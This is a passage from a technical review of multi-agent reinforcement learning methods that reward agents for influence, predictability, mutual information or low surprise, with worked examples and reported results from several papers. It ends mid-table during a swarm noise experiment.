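A reward can also involve another agent's policy directly. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent when its action changes what others do. In their basic version, agent 1 acts first and agent 2 can react. The influence reward is

c₁ = D( p(a₂ | a₁, s) ‖ p(a₂ | s) ),

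added up over all the agents that agent 1 might influence. Here p(a₂ | a₁, s) is agent 2's policy given what agent 1 did. To get p(a₂ | s), the program works out how agent 2 would have responded to each action that agent 1 could have taken, and averages these responses according to agent 1's own policy.

Suppose agent 2 usually gives way. It goes with probability 0.1 if agent 1 goes, and with probability 0.9 if agent 1 waits.

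| Agent 1's policy | Reward when it goes (bits) | Reward when it waits (bits) | Average reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes half the time | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Goes 90% of the time | 0.04 | 1.79 | 0.21 |
| Always goes | 0 | – | 0 |

Agent 2 reacts in the same way throughout, so agent 1 loses influence only because its behaviour has become more regular. An agent whose behaviour never varies has no influence. More regular behaviour also lowers agent 2's policy surprise, so in this case a reward for influence conflicts with a reward for being predictable.

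Jaques and colleagues prove that the average influence reward equals the *mutual information* between the two actions, which can be written

I(a₁; a₂ | s) = H(a₂ | s) − H(a₂ | a₁, s).

The first term is agent 2's average policy surprise for an observer who cannot see what agent 1 did, and the second is the same quantity for an observer who can. Influence is greatest when agent 2's behaviour varies a lot and agent 1's action explains the variation. A penalty on policy surprise would favour a partner that always does the same thing, but the influence reward is zero with such a partner.

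In the basic version, the program reads agent 2's policy directly. In a later experiment, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a model that predicts the other agents' next actions. They trained the model on cross-entropy, so its training loss is the average policy surprise. Training lowers this loss, but the agent earns no reward for that. Its reward depends on what the model implies about its effect on others. Because the predictions are poor for agents out of sight, an agent is rewarded only for influencing those it can see. Jaques and colleagues note that this may encourage agents to stay close together.

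The experiments tested the reward in two five-agent games in which an agent earns +1 for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and it cannot collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so a group that collects too many depletes its own supply. The table gives the collective reward at the end of training.

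| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, using a model of the other agents | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat training on the task reward alone. No single version beat the earlier method in both games, but that method requires agents to see one another's rewards, and the influence reward doesn't. The scores come from the best of many settings, with five training runs each. In Harvest, the researchers dropped runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because a group with one fewer harvester gets a deceptively high score.

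One agent in Cleanup learned to influence others by moving only when it was chasing an apple and otherwise standing still, while agents without the influence reward kept wandering. A teammate that saw it move could infer that there was an apple outside the teammate's own view. Under SMiRL, the agent's states would have had low surprise for much of the time, but its movements were informative because they were rare.

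An agent can influence others without helping them, for example by blocking their way through a passage. In a test with one agent shut in a box, the other agent opened the box in 88% of runs with the influence reward and in none without it. But in a game where closing the box had the most influence, the same reward could have led the agent to close it. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that it does not arise when influence passes only through messages, because the listener trains on the task reward alone and can ignore messages that do not help it. Consistent with this, agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

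### Familiar states and influence together

Sun, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Cooperative Multi-Agent Exploration via Surprise Minimization and Social Influence Maximization*, combine the two ideas in a method called S2MIA. Their reason is that agents that only minimise surprise easily become passive or overcautious, and then interact too little to learn to cooperate.

To reduce surprise, each agent i receives a weighted SMiRL reward in addition to the task reward, based on a density model of its own observations. This is state surprise as defined above. A teammate affects this surprise only by changing what agent i observes, so the method treats the teammate as part of the environment. To account for influence, the training objective includes the mutual information between agent i's action and the other agents' actions.

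The two parts can conflict. If two agents settle into one perfectly steady routine, they earn the most reward for familiar states, but their mutual information is zero. They can satisfy both parts by varying their actions together while keeping the resulting states familiar, as two people carrying a table might adjust their grip in response to each other.

The influence part also has a problem, because its mutual information is exactly zero if the agents choose simultaneously and each uses only its present observation and its own independent randomness. In that case, agent i's action gives no information about the others' actions once its observation is known. The mutual information can be positive if agents remember earlier steps or see one another's choices before acting, but the paper does not explain which of these applies.

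The estimate can also be positive when there is no influence. Sun and colleagues approximate the true conditional policy with a neural network, q, and describe the resulting formula as a lower bound on the mutual information. If two agents flip independent fair coins, the mutual information is 0. But if q wrongly assigns probability 1 to agent i choosing heads, the formula gives 1 bit, so it is not a lower bound. A standard bound averages log q over the actions the agents actually take, so a wrong q can only lower the estimate.

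Sun and colleagues added S2MIA to HAPPO, an existing algorithm for teams, and tested the combination in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which divides the joints of one simulated robot among several agents. They report that the combination clearly outperformed HAPPO alone and two other algorithms on all nine tasks, and learned faster at the start. They show learning curves for two of the tasks, averaged over ten runs of 10 million steps.

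The experiment does not separate the effects of the two parts, so the gain could come from familiar states, influence or both. A SMiRL term alone had already helped Berseth and colleagues' humanoid learn to walk. The limbs of one body also have little opportunity to lower surprise by moving away from each other, so a team of separate robots would better test whether influence prevents the withdrawal that Sun and colleagues want to avoid.

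### Surprising one's teammates on purpose

*Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2025) introduces SMPE², a method that rewards agents for what their teammates cannot yet predict. Each agent sees only part of the environment, so it learns to infer from its own observation what the others are observing. It compresses this inference into a short code z, and a learned filter removes the details that the agent cannot infer or does not need.

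The intrinsic reward is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has had a similar code before. To earn it, an agent has to reach observations that are new to it, which also give its teammates' models new examples to predict. The models' prediction errors rise at first, but training on these examples then improves the models. Kontogiannis and colleagues call this adversarial exploration, although all the agents share the same task.

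The teammates here predict observations, so their error is not policy surprise. An agent could walk in a straight line, with every action predictable, and still report a view that no teammate's model had predicted. Unlike a reward for being predictable, the method has agents accept surprise now to get better models later. This is temporary because the count reduces the reward for each kind of observation as it becomes common.

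Kontogiannis and colleagues tested SMPE² in a foraging game where several agents must pick up the same piece of food together. They report that it solved tasks on an 11 × 11 grid where every rival method scored zero, but that it also failed without its intrinsic reward. The agents needed new experience because a team acting at random almost never picks up any food in these tasks, and a reward for familiar states would not have helped them find it.

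These results are not enough to rank the methods, because Kontogiannis and colleagues compared SMPE² with several exploration methods but not with EMIX or S2MIA, and Sun and colleagues did not compare S2MIA with EMIX. The test environments also differ in how much exploration they require. In StarCraft II battles, enemies come to the agents whatever they do, while in the foraging game the agents get nothing unless they explore. A fair comparison would run all three methods in both kinds of environment and record state surprise and policy surprise separately, since a team could lower either one without lowering the other.

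## Rewarding agents for being predictable to one another

A designer can reward an agent for keeping its partner's policy surprise low, that is, for choosing actions the partner can foresee. This could help a team whose members cannot share plans. *ELIGN* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a reward, called expectation alignment. Its main example is cooperative navigation, where several agents must occupy an equal number of goals and each agent sees only what is near it. If they cannot anticipate one another, two agents may head for the same goal and leave another empty. The idea comes from a zoological theory that swarms and herds coordinate because each animal predicts its near neighbours and adjusts to them.

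### How ELIGN calculates the reward

1. Each agent i trains a *dynamics model* f_i, a small neural network that takes the agent's observation o_i and action a_i and predicts its next observation. Training reduces the squared error of these predictions.
2. In the ideal version, the program feeds o_i and a_i into the model of every neighbour j in view and compares each prediction with the observation o_i′ that follows. The reward is r_i = −(1/n) Σ ‖o_i′ − f_j(o_i, a_i)‖, where the sum runs over the n agents in view, including i itself.
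3. Agents that train separately have no access to one another's models. The working version therefore uses f_i in place of f_j, and keeps only the part of i's observation that j should also be able to see.
4. The program adds this reward to the task reward, with a weight of one divided by the number of entries in the observation.
5. If there are adversaries, the sign can be reversed. The agent then earns more when the predictions made from the adversaries' viewpoint are wrong.

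The prediction error serves as a proxy for surprise. If each prediction were the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance, surprise would rise with the square of the error.

Ma and colleagues tested three versions of ELIGN. One uses only the agent's own viewpoint, one averages over the team, and one reverses the sign for adversaries. They also tested curiosity rewards, which reward the agent for the same kind of error that ELIGN penalises.

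### Scores and standard errors

The main tests use a simple two-dimensional world in which agents can see a quarter of the way across it. The table gives the average task reward per episode over five training runs, with standard errors. The curiosity column covers the version that uses the agent's own predictions.

| Task | Task reward alone | Curiosity | Matching own predictions | Matching the team's | Misleading adversaries |
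|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, 3 agents | 139.1 ± 13.6 | 133.9 ± 7.7 | 155.9 ± 5.1 | 141.0 ± 8.0 | – |
| Navigation with unequal agents, 4 agents | 284.4 ± 12.8 | 286.2 ± 10.0 | 292.3 ± 9.2 | 311.7 ± 10.9 | – |
| Physical deception, 2 against 1 | 93.6 ± 8.6 | 68.8 ± 7.9 | 69.9 ± 4.5 | 101.7 ± 6.3 | 92.2 ± 4.2 |
| Predator and prey, 2 against 2 | −4.7 ± 2.4 | −6.5 ± 2.2 | −7.6 ± 2.6 | −7.7 ± 2.7 | −2.5 ± 1.7 |
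| Keep-away, 2 against 2 | 4.6 ± 3.3 | 11.9 ± 2.9 | 12.8 ± 4.3 | 3.0 ± 4.0 | 19.5 ± 5.1 |

Some version of ELIGN has the highest score in every row, but most margins are small compared with the errors. In cooperative navigation, rewarding agents for matching their own predictions added 16.8 points over the task reward alone, with a standard error of about 14.6 on the difference. Rewarding them for matching the team's predictions added 2 points. The clearest gain is in keep-away, where agents have to hold a goal and stop adversaries from reaching it. Rewarding agents for misleading the adversaries added 14.9 points, about two and a half standard errors. This result is suggestive, but it comes from the best of several versions in the most favourable of five tasks.

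In a football exercise with three attackers, agents given an extra reward for misleading adversaries scored 0.025 ± 0.001 (standard error), compared with 0.020 ± 0.001 for agents given only the task reward. Agents with a curiosity reward scored 0.024 ± 0.004, so the advantage over curiosity is negligible.

The ranking of methods changed with more agents. In cooperative navigation with five agents, rewarding agents for matching their own predictions scored 498.2 and the better curiosity reward scored 497.2. With six agents of different sizes and speeds, curiosity scored 702.7 and matching scored 646.7. Ma and colleagues suggest that such agents are harder to predict, which would make the matching reward misleading. In predator and prey with four on each side, the prey did best when rewarded for matching their own predictions (−9.1 ± 5.6) and worse when rewarded for misleading the predators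 (−21.4 ± 7.0), the opposite of the order in the smaller version.

The keep-away result also depended on the training method. When Ma and colleagues let the learning algorithm use every agent's observations and actions during training, agents trained on the task reward alone scored 35.8 ± 14.9, while agents also rewarded for misleading adversaries scored 8.7 ± 4.4.

The differences were larger when Ma and colleagues tested agents with new partners, taken from separate training runs. In five-agent cooperative navigation, these mixed teams scored 434.7 ± 6.4 with the task reward alone, 471.1 ± 5.0 when trained to match their own predictions and 512.0 ± 7.0 when trained to match the team's. In keep-away, they scored −2.8 ± 2.9 with the task reward alone and 27.2 ± 4.5 with a reward for misleading adversaries. These results are the best evidence in the paper that ELIGN helps agents coordinate.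 However, the mixed teams reuse agents from a small number of training runs, so scores may vary more with fresh training than the reported errors suggest. In cooperative navigation, the agents trained to match the team also stayed further from the goals on average (0.43, compared with 0.22 for the task reward alone), which is hard to reconcile with their higher score.

Ma and colleagues added random noise to the dynamics model's predictions in one cooperative and one competitive task. Scores fell as the model's error rose, and they concluded that ELIGN needs an accurate model. However, model error accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in scores (R² = 0.242). The noise also made the reward more random, which could slow learning regardless of what the reward was meant to encourage.

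### The choice of an action and its consequences

Ma and colleagues illustrate ELIGN with an agent that has a goal above it. Its neighbour expects it to go up, so going up should earn the agent more than going down. The reward formula does not produce this result, because the model receives the agent's action as an input. If the agent goes down, the model predicts its position after moving down. Once the model has learned how movement works, it predicts the results of both moves equally well, so both earn the same reward.

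A reward for being predictable to the neighbour would have to use a prediction made before the action is known. Suppose the neighbour gives "up" a probability of 0.8 and each of the four other actions 0.05. The policy surprise is then 0.32 bits if the agent goes up and 4.32 bits if it goes down. If the dynamics model is accurate and nothing else in view is moving, ELIGN's penalty is zero in both cases. It is also zero for an agent that picks among its five actions at random, even though no observer can predict what that agent will do.

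Early in training, the reward may still favour habits, because the model has seen few examples of the actions the agent rarely takes. This effect should be brief. Ma and colleagues report that the models' errors dropped within the first five to ten rounds of training, which continued until the best score had not changed for 100 rounds.

Using the neighbour's actual model would not solve the problem. Agent j's model learns from j's own movements, so it predicts what would happen if j were in i's place and took i's action, not which action i will choose. The stand-in uses none of the neighbour's knowledge and measures only the agent's own surprise at its next observation.

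The reward is therefore close to the penalty on unpredictable changes that Jarne Ornia and colleagues use for single agents. An accurate model's remaining errors come mostly from the behaviour of other agents and from things coming into view. In these tasks, an agent's observation lists every other agent's position, with zeros for any agent that is too far away. If a teammate unexpectedly comes into view at (0.6, 0.8), two entries jump from zero and the prediction error is at least 1. An agent can avoid such errors by keeping its distance from the others.

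Agents that keep apart to avoid surprises will also tend to occupy different goals, which would explain why matching one's own predictions did so well in cooperative navigation. That version gives no weight to what neighbours expect, so it should have been the weaker one if meeting expectations was what helped. Ma and colleagues did not test whether spacing explains the result, and the scores are too noisy to establish that either version is better. In keep-away, the score rose both when an agent was rewarded for errors in its own predictions (to 11.9) and when it was penalised for them (to 12.8), so it is hard to attribute either gain to the direction of the reward.

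Reversing the sign has a similar problem. It rewards an agent for hard-to-predict observations near an adversary, whether or not the adversary has been misled. The reward is also never negative, and the formula is undefined when no adversary is in view. If the program gives no reward in that case, an agent can increase its total just by staying close to its opponents. Staying close would itself be useful in keep-away, where agents have to block their opponents.

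Ma and colleagues used soft actor-critic, which also rewards random choices through a bonus for the policy's entropy, meant to help agents explore. With their weight of 0.1 and entropy in nats, choosing uniformly among five actions earns about 0.16 more per step than always choosing the same one. All the methods they compared had this bonus, so the comparison is fair, but nothing in ELIGN offsets it. They report rewards, occupied goals, collisions and distances, but not how well the agents foresee each other's actions, which is needed to tell whether they became more predictable.

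### Why standing still is the cheapest way to be predictable

A designer could correct the formula by rewarding agent 1 with the logarithm of the probability that agent 2 gave to agent 1's action. The highest possible reward is then 0 bits, and agent 1 receives it for any policy that agent 2 can predict perfectly, such as always standing still. Useful policies are usually harder to predict because they depend on things that only agent 1 can see.

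If agent 2 predicts agent 1's five actions from how often each has occurred so far, the totals from the shelter example apply here. Over 20 steps, an agent that never moves causes 13.4 bits of surprise, and one that moves five times in each of the four directions causes 46.8 bits, even if every move was the right response to something agent 2 could not see. Those moves are worth making only if they earn enough task reward to offset the extra surprise.

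Rewards for imitation have the same weakness. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) point out in *Wanting to be Understood* that two agents rewarded only for behaving similarly can both maximise their reward by doing nothing.

### Paying for actions that predict each other

Mutual information avoids this problem. The previous section used it to describe one agent's influence on another, and it can also be written from agent 1's side:

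I(a₁; a₂) = H(a₁) − H(a₁ | a₂).

The second term falls when agent 1's action is easy to predict from agent 2's. The first term falls when agent 1 becomes repetitive, so an agent that always does the same thing gains nothing. The following comparison covers five arrangements at the crossing from the first section, where an agent loses 1 point by waiting and each agent loses 4 if both go.

| Arrangement | H(a₁) (bits) | H(a₁ ∣ a₂) (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Average points lost by the pair |
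|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 always goes and agent 2 always waits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each goes with probability 1/4, independently | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 2 |
| A shared coin decides which one goes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but agent 2 disobeys one time in ten | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.4 |
| A shared coin tells both to go or both to wait | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

A reward for mutual information is higher for the shared coin than for the fixed arrangement, although the pair loses the same number of points under both. The last arrangement, in which the agents collide half the time, earns the same reward as the shared coin. The reward encourages coordination of any kind, and only the task reward can make that coordination useful.

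Kim, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add the mutual information between agents' actions to a team's task reward. As with S2MIA, this mutual information is zero when agents see the same state and choose independently, so Kim and colleagues feed the same random number z into every agent's policy. The agents' actions stay linked after training only if the agents still share a source for z.

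They also need an estimate of how well one action predicts another, so they train a network q to make that prediction. Agent i's reward becomes

r + β H(a_i) + (β/N) Σ [log q(a_i | a_j) + log q(a_j | a_i)],

where N is the number of agents, β is a weight and the sum runs over the other agents j. (All the terms also depend on the state.) The entropy term pays the agent for varying its behaviour, and the terms in brackets penalise policy surprise in both directions, given the other agent's action. With two agents and an accurate q, the shared coin earns each agent a bonus of β bits, while constant behaviour and independent coin flips both earn 0. Unlike S2MIA's formula, this one gives a true lower bound on the team's total mutual information, even if q is inaccurate.

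Kim and colleagues report that their method outperformed MADDPG, a standard algorithm for teams, and other methods in several games that require coordination. *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same split into entropy and prediction. It places the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues in the same family.

### Harvesting apples together

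The most extensive test with several runs is in Cuervo and Alzate's *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization* (2020). Ten agents collect apples in a game much like Harvest. An apple has a 10% chance of growing back at each step if more than four other apples are nearby, and it never grows back if none are. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. Each agent learns separately, and its training objective includes an estimate of the mutual information between its actions and those of the agents around it.

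The final results, averaged over 30 training runs, were:

| Measure | Without mutual information | With mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Apples per agent | 211.8 | 293.4 |
| Equality of shares (1 = equal) | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Share of time agents spent in the game | 0.51 | 0.82 |

The difference in apples is many times larger than the variation between runs. Agents in both groups first learned to harvest quickly, then depleted the field and began to shoot at each other. The group without the extra objective stayed in this state, while the other group largely stopped shooting and shared the apples almost equally.

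It is less certain that mutual information between actions was responsible. The program compares the agent's probabilities for its next action with an encoded picture of the other agents one step later, and does not use the actions themselves. It then trains a network to tell real pictures from averages of a model's predictions over the agent's possible actions. These averages may look unlike any real picture, so the network could tell the two apart even if the agent's behaviour had no connection with anyone else's.

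Cuervo and Alzate also note that maximising mutual information encourages higher entropy, and so more exploration. They did not test whether a larger entropy bonus alone would have helped agents escape the fighting. The mutual information rose, then fell as the agents' policies became more regular, because it cannot exceed the entropy of either agent's actions.

### Two agents that look for each other

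Fernando and colleagues ask whether such a reward can make agents seek each other out when they have no task. They suggest that people want to be understood as well as to understand, and they test this in a simulation of the *perceptual crossing* experiment. In that experiment, two people each move a marker along a circle and feel a buzz when it crosses the other person's marker, a stationary object or a "shadow" that follows the other marker at a fixed distance. Both people feel a buzz only when the two markers cross each other. Human pairs spend most of their time with each other, and some develop turn-taking games.

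In the simulation, each agent can move left, move right or stay, and has 100 steps per episode. Fernando and colleagues compared four kinds of reward over five runs each:

- *Curiosity* pays most when the agent made a confident prediction about the next crossing and was wrong.
- *Imitation* pays an agent for repeating a pattern of crossings that it has just felt while still, and for producing a pattern that it then feels again.
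- *Influence and impressionability* pays for mutual information between what the agent does and what it feels afterwards, and between what it feels and what it does afterwards.
- *Anticipation* uses the previous reward but delays each agent's actions by two steps, so that an agent has to foresee the other's behaviour to respond in time.

Curious agents showed no overall preference for each other, because they could always surprise themselves with an object. Under the other three rewards, agents spent more time with each other than with the objects or shadows. Agents rewarded for imitation settled into stereotyped patterns of crossing. The patterns varied more with influence and impressionability, and with the delay the two agents travelled round the circle together, occasionally stopping and catching up.

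The reward formulas make much of this result likely in advance. An agent can earn the mutual-information reward only when it feels a crossing begin or end while standing still. A stationary object can never cause this, so the agent earns nothing from it. A shadow can cause it, but the shadow's owner does not feel the crossing and so cannot respond. The reward selects for crossings with another agent, even though Fernando and colleagues did not have to tell the agents which crossings those were.

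The mutual-information reward is the difference between two estimates, one over the last 20 short stretches of behaviour and one over the first 15 of those 20. If a routine stays equally informative, the two estimates are nearly the same and the reward is small, which may help keep agents from repeating one pattern indefinitely.

A further test gives better evidence that the intrinsic reward is useful. At the start of each episode, agent 0 learns which half of the circle agent 1 should be in. It earns 1 point per step when agent 1 is there and loses 1 when it isn't. Agent 1 isn't told which half is correct and gets no task reward. It did not cooperate without the intrinsic reward, but with it, agent 0 learned to guide agent 1 to the correct half by interacting with it there. When Fernando and colleagues removed the reward for impressionability and kept only the one for influence, the agents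 still sought each other out in the original experiment but did worse in this one. The learned routines are specific to each pair, and they did not test the agents with new partners.

### Being predictable and being legible

An agent is *predictable* if an observer can foresee its actions and *legible* if an observer can work out its goal from them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a predictable agent is not necessarily legible. For example, a robot that never moves is perfectly predictable but reveals nothing about its goal.

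Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, reward legibility directly. Their agent, Alice, knows the goal of each episode, and a second agent, Bob, has to infer it by watching her. Alice's objective adds β times the mutual information between her action and the goal,

I(a; g | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | g, s).

If the observers' beliefs are accurate, this quantity is the average policy surprise of an observer who does not know the goal, minus the average for an observer who does. A positive β rewards Alice for revealing the goal, and a negative β rewards her for hiding it. Alice trains alone, without a model of Bob, and the designer only has to know whether Bob will be a friend or a rival.

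Strouse and colleagues first used a 5 × 5 grid with possible goals in the top left and top right corners. When rewarded for sharing her goal, Alice moved left or right immediately. When rewarded for hiding it, she went up as far as she could before turning, which took no extra steps. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it. These figures use the best of ten Bobs for each of five Alices, so they reflect a capable observer, and a weaker one might miss Alice's signals.

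In a second game, Alice could take a key that fitted only one door, or go further for a master key that fitted both and so did not reveal her goal. When rewarded for hiding her goal, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs. Bob reached the door first or tied with her in nearly every episode when she did not hide her goal, and in far fewer than half when she did.

The grid can also be used to compare legibility with predictability. Suppose Alice starts in the middle of the bottom row and the two goals are equally likely. Her first move could follow one of three rules:

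| Rule for the first move | Surprise if the observer does not know the goal (bits) | Surprise if the observer knows it (bits) | Information about the goal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go up, whatever the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go sideways towards the goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go left or right at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The only move that reveals an agent's goal surprises an observer who does not know that goal. A penalty on policy surprise treats this move like a random one, whereas a reward for legibility distinguishes them.

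Alice has to take four steps up and two sideways. If she goes sideways first, an observer has 1 bit of surprise at the first step and none afterwards. If she goes up first, that 1 bit comes at the fifth step instead. The total is the same because she cannot reach the right corner without revealing which one it is. But with a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty at the fifth step counts only 0.66 times as much as one at the first, so an agent penalised for its partner's surprise would keep its goal hidden for as long as possible. A teammate waiting to know which corner to take would then find out four steps later than it could have.

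## Groups in which every agent avoids surprise

Two agents that want to avoid surprise help each other by being repetitive. Once they have done the same thing together for a while, each can predict the next round, and a change by either would surprise both. The pattern is then a *convention*, which persists because everyone expects it. Surprise can be low whether the convention is productive or wasteful.

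### Habits in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

Suppose the agents play many rounds, and each keeps a density model of the four joint outcomes,

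p(outcome) = (count + 1) / (t + 4),

where t is the number of rounds so far. If surprise is the only reward, every constant pattern is equally good. Twenty rounds of any single outcome produce log₂ 1,771 = 10.8 bits of surprise in total. Over those rounds each agent collects 60 points from mutual cooperation or 20 from mutual defection, and if one agent always exploits the other, they collect 100 and 0.

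Suppose each agent's reward is now its payoff minus its surprise in bits, so surprise has a weight of 1. After nine identical rounds, the usual outcome has probability 10/13 and a surprise of 0.38 bits. Each of the others has probability 1/13 and a surprise of 3.70 bits, so any change from the usual outcome adds 3.32 bits of surprise.

| Outcome of the last nine rounds | Payoffs | Most an agent can gain in points by changing alone for one round | Net of the extra surprise |
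|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 2 | −1.32 |
| One defects, the other cooperates | 5 and 0 | 1 (the exploited agent) | −2.32 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | −1 | −4.32 |

Cooperation continues in the next round because defecting gains 2 points but incurs a penalty of 3.32. Mutual defection also continues. So does exploitation, because the exploited agent would gain only 1 point by defecting.

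The surprise term favours repeating whatever outcome occurred first. In the opening round, all four outcomes have probability 1/4, so the surprise term favours none of them. Agents that look one round ahead therefore follow their payoffs and defect, and the surprise term then makes them more likely to keep defecting. After n identical rounds, a new outcome is log₂(n + 1) bits more surprising than the repeated one. If the agents had started by cooperating, four rounds would have been enough for the surprise term to outweigh the 2-point temptation to defect.

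Both agents have to switch to cooperation at the same time to leave mutual defection. The table compares two agents that switch after nine rounds of defection with two that keep defecting.

| Round after the switch | Probability of mutual cooperation | Probability of mutual defection without the switch | Extra surprise (bits) | Net gain per agent | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/13 | 10/13 | 3.32 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
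| 2 | 2/14 | 11/14 | 2.46 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| 3 | 3/15 | 12/15 | 2.00 | 0 | −1.78 |
| 4 | 4/16 | 13/16 | 1.70 | 0.30 | −1.48 |
| 7 | 7/19 | 16/19 | 1.19 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The switch loses in the first two rounds, breaks even in the third and gains from the fourth onward. The running total becomes positive in the seventh.

### What a longer horizon changes

The figures so far compare one round at a time, so they don't establish that a policy is an equilibrium of the whole game. An agent that plans ahead can accept a temporary rise in surprise, as a single agent can when it enters a shelter.

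Planning ahead makes cooperation less secure. Against a partner that always cooperates, an agent that defects in every remaining round gets 2 more points per round than it would by cooperating. Its extra surprise is given by the same column of the table above, so defecting is worthwhile if at least seven rounds remain. A partner that retaliates prevents this. If the partner defects in every round after the first defection, the defector gets 5 points once and then 1 per round instead of 3, and it never comes out ahead.

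Mutual defection is stable without such a threat. An agent that cooperates against a constant defector loses a point every round and has more surprise, so two agents that always defect are in equilibrium for any number of rounds and any positive weight on surprise. Exploitation is less stable, because after nine rounds of it the exploited agent does better by defecting permanently if at least 27 rounds remain.

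A longer horizon helps agents escape mutual defection only if they can coordinate the change or if one expects the other to follow its lead, and the surprise term provides neither the coordination nor the expectation.

### A hundred agents that predict their neighbours

Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, studied how a swarm behaves when all its agents try to make their surroundings predictable. Each agent has two neural networks. The *actor* chooses the agent's next action from its current sensor readings and last action, and the *predictor* forecasts its sensor readings one step ahead.

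The agents move on a square grid whose opposite edges join, so an agent leaving on one side reappears on the other. Each agent has 14 sensors, which report whether nearby cells are empty (0) or occupied (1). The sensors cover a block three cells wide that reaches two cells ahead of the agent and two behind. At every step, an agent either turns by 90 degrees or tries to move forward one cell, and it stays put if that cell is occupied.

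An evolutionary algorithm finds the networks' weights:

1. It creates 50 random pairs of networks.
2. It tests each pair by copying it into all 100 agents, placing them at random and running the swarm for 500 steps. It does this ten times and keeps the lowest score.
3. It selects pairs with high scores, changes some of their weights at random and tests the results.
4. It repeats this for 100 generations.

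The score is the average of 1 − |p − s| over all agents, sensors and steps, where p is the prediction and s is the reading. The actor affects the score only by changing the readings the predictor has to forecast. Because the score measures accuracy rather than surprise in bits, a completely confident wrong prediction loses 1 point, whereas its surprise would be infinite. These agents therefore have less reason to avoid rare events than agents with a logarithmic reward.

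Kaiser and Hamann kept the number of agents at 100 and varied the grid's side length from 11 to 30 cells, with 50 evolutionary runs for each size. The median accuracy of the best pairs ranged from 0.71 on the 15 × 15 grid to 0.93 on the 29 × 29 grid.

Much of this difference comes from the amount of empty space. If agents are spread at random, a predictor that always predicts an empty cell scores about 0.56 on the 15 × 15 grid and 0.88 on the 29 × 29 grid. The evolved pairs improved on this predictor by similar proportions, making about a third fewer errors on the smaller grid and about 40% fewer on the larger one.

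### Patterns that hold themselves still

The swarms formed nine recognisable patterns. On crowded grids, the agents mostly gathered in clusters. With more space, they formed pairs and lines or spread out. Exact arrangements, such as square lattices and swirls of four agents, were rare. The 16 × 16 grid had the greatest variety, with seven of the nine patterns.

In every pattern, the agents keep their view from changing. In a line, each agent faces along the line and keeps trying to move forward, but the agent in front blocks it. The agents at the ends face inwards. In a square lattice, nothing blocks the agents, so they stay in place by turning. The lattice looks the same after each quarter turn, so their readings stay constant.

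The patterns may form in large part because the agents have no action for standing still. The predictor receives the current readings as input, so if all the agents could stop, it could copy those readings and score 1.0 in any arrangement. Because the agents must turn or try to move forward, they need surroundings that block them or look alike from several sides to score well. Adding a "stay" action would probably produce fewer patterns and higher scores.

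To measure how much evolution contributed, Kaiser and Hamann compared the evolved pairs with random ones. In one comparison, they generated 5,000 random pairs, kept the most accurate and repeated this 50 times, to match the number of pairs evolution had tested. The evolved pairs were more accurate on every grid. They also assembled a larger share of the swarm into its main pattern on grids with sides of 19 or more, but not significantly so on smaller ones. The mix of patterns differed significantly on only two of the twenty grid sizes. Selecting for accuracy therefore produces much the same patterns with either search method, although lines, pairs and squares appeared most often with evolution.

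Kaiser and Hamann also tried *novelty search*, which selects agents whose behaviour differs from earlier behaviour. On each of two grids, the full set of 250,000 candidates it produced included more kinds of pattern than surprise minimisation did, but with fewer agents in place. Its 50 tidiest candidates were tidier than the surprise minimisers and were mostly clusters. They acknowledge that taking the best candidate for each pattern would beat surprise minimisation on variety and quality. The advantage of minimising surprise is that nobody has to sort through candidates afterwards to get a finished pattern.

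### Noise, damage and instructions

In another experiment, each sensor gave the wrong reading with a fixed probability. The table gives the results on the 20 × 20 grid, from 20 runs at each noise level. The third column is the score for always predicting an empty cell in a randomly scattered swarm, assuming predictions are scored against the noisy readings.

| Wrong readings | Median accuracy | Always predicting "empty" | Runs ending in random dispersion |
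|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.805 | 0.752 | 40% |
| 5% | 0.768 | 0.727 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.725 | 0.702 | 85% |
| 15% | 0.699 | 0.676 | 100% |

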